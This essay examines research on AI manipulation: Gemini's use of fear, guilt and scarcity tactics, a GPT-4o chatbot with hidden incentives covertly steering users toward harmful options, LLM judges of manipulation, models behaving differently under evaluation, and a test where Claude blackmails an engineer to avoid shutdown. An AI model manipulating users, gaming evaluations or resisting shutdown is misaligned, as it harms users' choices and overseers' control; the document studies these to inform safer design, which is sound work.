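Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model manipulated people, which they call its propensity, by counting its use of eight tactics: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, disparaging an outside group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, making false promises, pressing them to conform, and inventing urgency or scarcity. Another language model checked each response in the public policy experiments for these tactics.

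Gemini used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers had told it to, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a hidden goal, with no instruction to use these tactics. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of outsiders.

To measure effectiveness, the researchers recorded whether participants strengthened their existing opinion or changed sides, and whether they then took either of the two actions. The table shows where the differences between the three groups were statistically significant. "Goal only" means the model had a hidden goal, and "goal and tactics" means it also had instructions to manipulate.

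| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion grew stronger | Both AI groups above cards | Goal and tactics highest, then goal only, then cards | Goal only below cards |
| Changed sides | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Goal and tactics above the other two |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both AI groups above cards | No difference | No difference |
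| Committed money | No difference | Both AI groups above cards | No difference |

In public policy, the share of responses containing a manipulative tactic more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the outcomes changed significantly. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the comparison is fair, and it is the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy. The instructions did strengthen opinions about investments and get people to switch supplements, but the researchers did not count tactics in those subjects, so we don't know how much more manipulative the model became there.

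The researchers also checked whether particular tactics were associated with changes in belief. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These correlations are harder to interpret because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting its arguments, so the appeal could result from the failure to persuade rather than cause it.

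The comparison with the cards is also hard to interpret because Gemini, unlike the cards, could answer questions and tailor its arguments. It may have changed more minds simply because a conversation is more engaging than six short statements, which is one of the researchers' explanations for its success in finance. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest argument. The cards also seem to have been unusually convincing in the health experiments, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other people. That would make Gemini look less effective there.

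Responses also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, where 22 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves on health and public policy, even though their opinions strengthened less often. But the comparisons pooled the different conditions, and the policies differed by country. The results therefore show that people responded differently overall, but not that Indians are easier or harder to manipulate.

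### What a count of tactics leaves out

The 8.8% figure depends heavily on how manipulation is defined. Whenever Gemini had a goal that people did not know about, it presented them with one side of an issue. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, many of these conversations might be manipulative throughout, even those that contain none of the eight tactics.

Counting tactics could also make legitimate persuasion look like manipulation. A model that explains to someone why they are about to lose their savings to a fraudster gives them good reason to be afraid. Under Anthropic's rule, this would be an accurate and relevant appeal to emotion, but a simple count of fear appeals could treat it the same way as a groundless scare. Klenk's observation that we often cannot tell from the words alone whether someone is manipulating also applies to chatbots.

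Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight tactics after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who considered them the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. This method is reasonable, but any short list may leave out tactics that a particular model tends to use. A study of purchases and personal problems suggests that such omissions could be serious.

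### The 2025 experiment with hidden incentives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants a chatbot to help them with three decisions. Some participants had to choose products, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, and others had to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be best and three to be harmful. One harmful product was cheap at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

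Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The neutral chatbot had instructions to give unbiased help that would benefit the user. A second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. Its instructions offered 100 points for success, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology research.

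| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shifted towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for harmful shifts in purchases, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had only a hidden goal, but the difference is large either way. The harmful shifts include moves from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted had preferred the best option at first.

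The list of strategies made almost no difference to these results. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal alone is enough to cause harm and that no sophisticated tactics are needed. This fits DeepMind's results on public policy, but the conclusion is a little too strong, because even the chatbot without the list had considerable help in manipulating people. It had information about each user's personality, and the researchers had told it to consider the vulnerabilities that came with that personality and to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions.

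The third chatbot's most common strategy was what the researchers call pleasure induction, which it used in 45.8% of its responses about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases. Guilt trips appeared in only 5.1% and 2.4% of these responses, and fabricated information in 1.9% and 3.9%. None of DeepMind's eight tactics clearly covers making someone feel good. If other models behave similarly, a count based on those eight could miss many of the responses in which they use a strategy.

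Most participants did not seem to notice anything wrong. Among those making purchases, 86.8% found the chatbot with a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In their overall impressions, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, rising to 28.9% for the chatbot that also had strategies. With emotional problems, the figures for the two manipulative chatbots were 8.1% and 9.7%. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have had suspicions that they didn't mention.

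Participants made hypothetical decisions for an imaginary user whose needs the researchers had written. People might be more careful with their own money or friendships, or they might be easier to influence, since a real conflict would involve emotions absent from an invented one. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can covertly steer people's stated preferences towards bad options, but the percentages may differ in ordinary use or with newer models.

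### Models as judges of manipulation

People who fail to notice manipulation can't report it, so researchers increasingly use language models to look for it. To test one such model, Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 responses from 271 conversations, some with real people and some synthetic. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels for the tactics in these responses, and experts and the researchers added more. The team then compared all these labels with the answers of the model, which had been given a few worked examples.

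The researchers used the judge only for public policy because they had checked its quality only on that subject. This was sensible, since false urgency in an argument about railways may look different from false urgency in advice about a supplement, where a real deadline or medical danger might exist.

Agreement with human raters is an uncertain standard because a model could closely match one group's ratings but not another's. Someone who reads a transcript with a list of tactics will notice things that the person in the conversation does not. Raters may also respond to more than the words. In the study by Niker and colleagues, people found the same influence less manipulative when it came from a close friend who shared their worldview.

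A judge who reads only a chatbot's replies also cannot see its instructions, which may contain the best evidence of manipulation if the chatbot has a hidden goal but uses honest-sounding arguments. A model reviewing its own message is better placed because it has those instructions. The third chatbot in the 2025 study chose a strategy before it wrote a reply, so a model can at least select a manipulative tactic deliberately. That is easier than recognising manipulation in a message it wrote without such a plan.

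Many tests don't use human participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe several, including DarkBench, which checks single replies for manipulative patterns such as flattery, and OpenDeception, in which AI agents play both sides of a conversation. They object that manipulation is an interaction between two parties, and that simulated users may not behave like real ones. Their own results support the second point, since Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in artificial conversations than with people. A test with simulated users could therefore exaggerate how often a model manipulates.

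A test could also make a model look better than it is if the model can tell that it is being tested. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that suspends its undesirable behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards.

Judging consent is a different task from recognising manipulation. The replications in *The Generative Reasonable Person* suggest that models can reproduce part of the lay concept of consent, but they do not show whether models can recognise manipulation. A model that fully reproduced the lay concept would probably classify Marvin as having consented to his surgery, but it might not identify the surgeon's conduct as manipulation.

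## Which standard an AI system should apply to its own persuasion

An AI system that judged its own conduct by the lay concept of consent would often approve of conduct that people would condemn. Suppose a bank's AI assistant helps customers decide what to do with their savings. Nora has $10,000 and tells the assistant that she won't open any account with a monthly fee. The bank's one-year account costs $3 a month, but the assistant tells her there is no fee, and she opens the account. If laypeople judge Nora as they judged Marvin and Ellen, most of them will say that she consented, but that wouldn't rule out that the assistant manipulated her.

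### The argument for the lay standard

The inference needs several premises:

1. An assistant manipulates a user only if it overrides the user's will.
2. Users' own concept of consent should settle when an assistant has overridden their will.
3. On that concept, a lie overrides someone's will only if it is about what the act itself is.
4. So an assistant that lies only about other things, such as fees, does not manipulate its users.

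Sommers does not make this argument, but its second premise has some appeal. Developers who decide what counts as overriding a user's will are deciding for millions of people, and it seems presumptuous to use a theory that most of those people reject. Sommers discusses two legal scholars who say something similar about criminal law. Paul Robinson wants it to follow ordinary people's judgments of justice, and Joshua Kleinfeld thinks a community governs itself only if its law reflects its norms. Both add that people are less likely to obey laws that strike them as unfair.

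Sommers replies that a community can be wrong, since moral intuitions can be "tribal, short-sighted, and cruel". She thinks the lay concept of consent may well fail moral scrutiny, because it holds everyone to one standard regardless of what they care about. She also thinks the right theory of consent may differ between contexts, such as police searches and advertising, and that we cannot discover it through surveys.

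The phrase "users' own concept" is also ambiguous between the majority's concept and each user's. If Nora is one of the many people who disagree with the majority, an assistant that applies the majority's concept to her is not deferring to her. Letting each user set her own standard would be more respectful. But Nora has said that she won't pay a monthly fee, so an assistant that deferred to her could hardly justify lying to her about one.

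Someone might defend the lay distinction on its merits. Sommers cites Stephen Shute and Jeremy Horder, who argue that a person tricked into handing over property acts more voluntarily than someone whose property is stolen. This is plausible, and it is a reason to treat fraud and theft as different wrongs, but it doesn't make fraud permissible.

The third premise fits most of Sommers's stories, though not the one about HIV. But it supports the assistant less than it seems to, because agreeing to open the account is different from agreeing to pay the fee. Whether participants thought Jennifer had consented to her fee depended largely on whether her contract mentioned it. So people would probably say that Nora consented to the account, but their view of the fee would depend on the small print. The bank could then make the assistant's lie acceptable by adding a sentence that it knows hardly anyone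 will read. A rule about what an assistant may say should not depend on whether the bank has added that sentence.

The first premise is the weakest. Janice could have refused to lend Mike her car, yet he manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators exploit people's capacity to act for reasons and do not extinguish it, which explains how this is possible. The assistant's lie succeeds because Nora can still compare accounts, remember that she dislikes fees and choose accordingly. We can therefore say that the assistant manipulated her even if it never overrode her will.

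### Conduct rules and decision rules

Sommers's participants judged whether a person who had been lied to had still consented, whereas an assistant has to decide whether to lie.

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, the legal scholar Dan-Cohen (1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which guide the public's behaviour, from decision rules, which direct officials' response to it. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves are addressed to different people and require different acts. Bentham thought the instruction to judges implied the rule for everyone else, but Dan-Cohen denies that the two have to match.

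To show why, he imagines that the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so that each group hears only the rules meant for it. He calls this acoustic separation. In cases of duress, where someone commits a crime because of a threat, lawmakers might want judges to spare a defendant who gave in to pressure that the judges themselves might not have resisted. But they would not want to tell the public that crimes under pressure are excusable, because this could weaken the resolve of people who would otherwise have held out. With acoustic separation, they could give judges a lenient decision rule and the public a strict conduct rule.

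Similarly, laypeople seem to condemn the liar while still treating the consent as valid. One participant in the study about Kevin's lie expressed both judgments: "What Kevin did was immoral, but it doesn't make the sex non-consensual." An assistant that wants to follow lay opinion about its own behaviour should look at what people think of the lie, rather than whether they think the consent is valid.

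Dan-Cohen says that whether a decision rule and a conduct rule should match depends on the policies behind them, and that there are often good reasons for them to match. The distinction therefore does not prove that an assistant needs a strict rule, and a developer could in principle allow it to do anything that leaves the user's consent valid. But the best reasons for leniency about consent do not apply to the assistant. Leniency protects people like Melanie, who bought Jessica's bracelet in good faith, and the nurse at Marvin's operation. They could not have known what somebody else said in private, whereas the assistant has access to the whole conversation.

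Dan-Cohen warns that a lenient decision rule can weaken the conduct rule once the public hears about it. Language models may be especially prone to this problem because their training data includes court decisions and survey results alongside rules of behaviour. A model that has learned that most people think deceived patients consent could take this as permission to deceive patients. Neither Dan-Cohen nor Sommers was writing about AI, so this is an extrapolation from their work. If it is right, developers should tell their models explicitly that a user's consent can be valid even when the model should not have obtained it the way it did.

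### What acceptance and silence show

A company might hope to avoid these questions by watching how users react. If the assistant were manipulating people, surely they would object.

Sommers gives a reason to doubt this. Research on legal injuries has found that most victims never pursue the claims they are entitled to, often because they don't see themselves as victims or because they blame themselves. She expects the same of deceived people who think they gave valid consent.

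Small print can make people even less likely to complain. In Jennifer's case, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that only 8% of participants would have complained to the company or taken a similar step when her contract mentioned the fee, compared with 32% when it did not. They suspect that even these figures exaggerate how many people would really act. They also describe Vertrue, a marketing company that sold memberships over the phone with a supposedly risk-free trial and disclosed the later charges only in the small print. Vertrue did this for over two decades before it had to repay nearly $30 million to more than 500,000 customers.

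A rough calculation shows that a customer's silence can be weak evidence that an assistant was honest. Suppose we think it equally likely that the assistant lied to Nora about the fee or told her the truth, and we then learn that she is paying it without complaint. Suppose also that every customer who hears the truth and signs up does the same. If deceived customers behave as participants said they would in Jennifer's place, 73% of them will also pay without complaint when the small print mentions the fee, so the probability that the assistant was honest rises from 50% to only about 58% (1 ÷ 1.73). If the small print doesn't mention the fee, the figure is 15% and the probability rises to about 87%, which makes silence fairly good evidence. But both figures come from people who imagined discovering the fee. A customer who never finds out that an assistant frightened her on purpose has nothing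 to complain about, so her silence is even weaker evidence of honesty.

Praise is not much more reliable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs or lead her to judge or act in ways that don't reflect her own values. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand posing a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The paper also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, and those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

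These ratings don't measure manipulation. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to her partner may be getting exactly what she asked for, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a real desire to defer. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so users may have liked something else about them. Still, some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". People can evidently approve of an influence at the time and reject it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found a related problem in a preference model, which developers use to score an assistant's answers during training. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to responses with more disempowerment potential.

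### Five standards applied to a savings account

Since neither the lay concept of consent nor the user's reaction will do, an assistant needs some other way to recognise manipulation. There are at least five standards it could use, including the lay one for comparison. An assistant manipulates a user if it:

1. lies about what she is agreeing to;
2. says something false without which she would have refused;
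3. influences her in a way that would fail if she knew about it;
4. influences her in a way that bypasses her reasons; or
5. influences her in a way that harms her.

The second standard follows Dougherty, and Bromwich and Millum, in giving weight to whatever would have changed this particular person's mind. The third is close to Alan Strudler's suggestion that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Taken literally, the fourth would not cover the lie about the fee, because Nora reasons well from a false premise. Moti Gorin's version, which describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, is better. Nora has a reason to refuse the account, and the lie keeps her from responding to it. The fifth resembles the harm condition in the EU's ban.

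Now suppose that the account pays enough interest to leave Nora better off than she is now, even after the fee. The conversation could go in six ways:

- The assistant tells her she is opening an insured savings account, but puts her money into a stock fund, which she would have refused.
- It lies about the fee.
- It describes the account accurately but deliberately leaves out that she can't withdraw her money for a year.
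- It dwells on true stories about pensioners who couldn't afford heating, because frightened customers sign up sooner.
- It says that it works for the bank, recommends the account, and gives her the main reasons for and against.
- After she has opened the account, it sends her the monthly reminders to save that she asked for.

The table shows which of these cases would be manipulation under each standard. The verdicts come from applying the definitions, since no study has asked participants about these cases.

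| What the assistant does | Essential lie | Deal-breaking falsehood | Would fail if disclosed | Bypasses reasons | Harms the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribes the product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the fund falls |
| Lies about the fee | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omits the one-year lock | No | No | Probably | Yes | If she needs the money |
| Plays on fear | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
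| Argues openly | No | No | No | No | If the advice is bad |
| Sends requested reminders | No | No | No | No | No |

The lay standard forbids the assistant only from swapping one product for another. A standard that forbids deal-breaking falsehoods is better, since it protects Nora from the lie about the fee, but an assistant could meet it and still hide the lock or frighten her into signing.

The disclosure standard works well for the lock. An assistant that said "I'm not mentioning one of the conditions, because it might put you off" could hardly expect the omission to work. The standard is less reliable when the assistant uses fear. If it admitted why it had chosen those stories, Nora might be annoyed and still be too frightened to refuse, just as Janice felt guilty while seeing exactly what Mike was doing. Strudler allows for this, because he does not claim that his description covers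 every kind of manipulation. The standard can also be too strict, since a friendly remark meant to calm a nervous customer may stop working if the assistant explains its purpose.

Asking whether an influence bypasses reasons seems to give the best verdicts in the table, but it is the hardest standard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "reasons" could mean several things, including what is actually good for Nora and what seems good from her point of view. If her dislike of fees is irrational, because the account would make her richer anyway, it is unclear whether the fee gives her a reason to refuse. The natural choice for an assistant is to start from the user's own goals, since she can state them and correct the assistant if it misunderstands. On this reading, Nora's rule about fees counts as a reason. The assistant may tell her that the rule is costing her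 money, but it may not lie to get around it.

The reminders tell Nora nothing new, so someone might object that they bypass reasons too, but she has already decided to save and wants help sticking to her decision. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, note that many people willingly submit to persuasion, for instance when they sign up for coaching or a weight-loss programme. Nora's request for reminders would not cover a message that shamed her for missing a month.

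Harm is the worst standard for the assistant to apply to its own conduct. It would excuse the lie about the fee because Nora comes out ahead, and it may condemn honest advice that turns out badly. Manipulating someone for her own good is still manipulation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Honest persuasion can also do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to feed a child a nutritious meal when nobody could have known that the child was allergic to one of the ingredients. A regulator has good reason to use harm to decide whom to fine, but the assistant has to choose its words before any harm has happened.

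### Objections to strict standards

Even if laypeople are too lenient about lies, the alternative standards may be too demanding. An assistant may not know what a user's deal-breakers are. Nora announced hers, but many customers don't think about fees until they have paid one. This is a serious objection to making an assistant responsible for everything that might have changed a user's mind, but not to a ban on lying, because the assistant can tell Nora the truth about fees without knowing whether she cares about them. The problem arises with omissions, because an account may have dozens of conditions and nobody wants to hear them all.

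An assistant can deal with much of this by asking, "Is there anything that would rule an account out for you?", which takes a few seconds to answer. Follow-up questions about fees, risk and access to the money would cover what most savers care about, and a customer with an unusual condition would have a chance to mention it. The assistant will still miss some deal-breakers, but if it has asked and answered truthfully, it is in the same position as Candace, who did not know where her skis had come from.

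Asking people what matters to them is also risky, because a dishonest assistant could use their answers to choose its lies. Yadira could deceive Dashawn so effectively because she knew he worried about refugees. Asking therefore cannot replace a ban on lying.

Strict standards might also condemn much ordinary tact. Shlomo Cohen counts many ways of easing awkwardness and calming insecurities as manipulation, and he thinks they matter too much to human relationships for manipulation to be inherently bad. Sarah Buss makes a similar point about courtship, which often involves behaviour we could fairly call manipulative. An assistant that breaks the news of an overdraft gently is doing something similar, but this seems easy to distinguish from the fear appeal. Gentle wording gives Nora the same facts and doesn't push her towards any decision. It would become a problem if the assistant used her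 relief to sell her the account.

Framing is more difficult. The assistant has to mention either the interest or the fee first, and the order may affect what Nora does. Some defenders of nudges conclude that there is nothing wrong with choosing the order for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him.

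This is a good reply, but it leaves open what the assistant should do instead. Jones could have stood still, whereas the assistant must put something first, even if it knows the effect of each order. A reasonable policy would be to choose the order that makes the accounts easiest to compare. For instance, it could begin with how much money Nora would have in each account after a year, with fees subtracted.

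The most important objection is that an assistant afraid of manipulating people will withhold useful advice. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence others. She points out that not offering helpful advice, or not trying to stop a drunk guest from driving home, is the opposite vice. Suppose Nora says she is about to send her savings to a stranger who has promised to double them in a month. If an assistant, to avoid frightening her, replied only that the choice was hers, it would fail her badly.

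The reasons standard allows a warning that frightens her, because her fear would fit the danger. So overcaution is mainly a problem for crude lists of forbidden tactics. Every standard in the table except the harm standard lets the assistant argue openly for what it thinks is best.

El-Sayed and colleagues say that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shame a client about her body, so neither label fits the whole session. The client could still ask the coach to keep the evidence and drop the shaming, and a developer can ask the same of an assistant.

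These objections suggest combining the standards. An assistant could have a firm rule against influencing a user with anything it believes to be false, whether or not the falsehood is essential or a deal-breaker. It would also mention the drawbacks the user has said she cares about and those most people in her position would want to know. For emotional appeals and framing, it would ask whether the influence helps her respond to her own reasons, and would treat its own reluctance to disclose the influence as a warning sign. Sommers does not propose such a rule, and it is much stricter than the lay concept of consent. But it may be no stricter than what laypeople expect of one another, given how harshly Sommers's participants judged people who lied.

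The lay concept would still be useful for predicting how others will react. If Nora sues the bank, her lawyer may be able to use it to predict how a jury will view her signature.

### Whether an assistant can judge its own influence

An assistant can follow this combined rule only if it can tell when it is breaking it. Lies are the easiest violations to detect, because the assistant can compare what it is about to say with the terms of the account. Its reasons for choosing an argument are harder to establish.

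People often don't know their own reasons either. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. An assistant that checked whether it was trying to pressure Nora might wrongly conclude that it wasn't.

Some systems, such as software that automatically keeps whichever web page sells most, may have no relevant intention. Baron argues that manipulation requires only aiming to get someone to do something and being reckless about the means. If so, an assistant could assess whether it has taken enough care over how it is influencing Nora. Part of the evidence is in the conversation, such as whether the assistant ever mentioned the lock.

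The assistant should check the whole conversation, not just its latest message. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long exchanges allow persuasion in small steps that may go unnoticed. Thirty messages about the account could each be accurate and mild, but if they all mentioned a benefit and none mentioned a drawback, Nora would get a distorted picture. Counting manipulative tactics would not reveal this. A low count also would not show that the assistant had little influence, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such tactics does not consistently predict whether people change their minds.

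### Listed rules and explained reasons

A developer also has to decide how to teach a model such a rule. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model finds out that an engineer is having an affair and can blackmail him to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although they looked much less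 like the test. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. When preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

These results favour explaining to an assistant why manipulation is wrong, rather than only giving it a list of forbidden tactics. A list might include rules against lying about fees or hiding a lock, but it would not cover every trick. For example, the assistant could truthfully tell Nora that most customers choose this account, without adding that they do so because the bank selects it by default. The list might not rule this out, but a model that had also learned that users should be able to respond to their own reasons would be more likely to recognise that the statistic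 gives Nora hardly any reason to choose the account.

However, the experiment compared examples of good behaviour with examples that also gave reasons, not a listed rule with an explained one. The main tests were about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes, so we don't know whether the result holds for persuasion. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, and they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

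They also think it is sensible to train a model directly against some narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting around its safeguards. Lying about a fee is arguably a narrow problem too, because the assistant can check the claim against the account's terms. Misleading emphasis takes too many forms to train against directly, so explaining the reasons against it probably matters more. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that teaching principles and showing good examples work best together.
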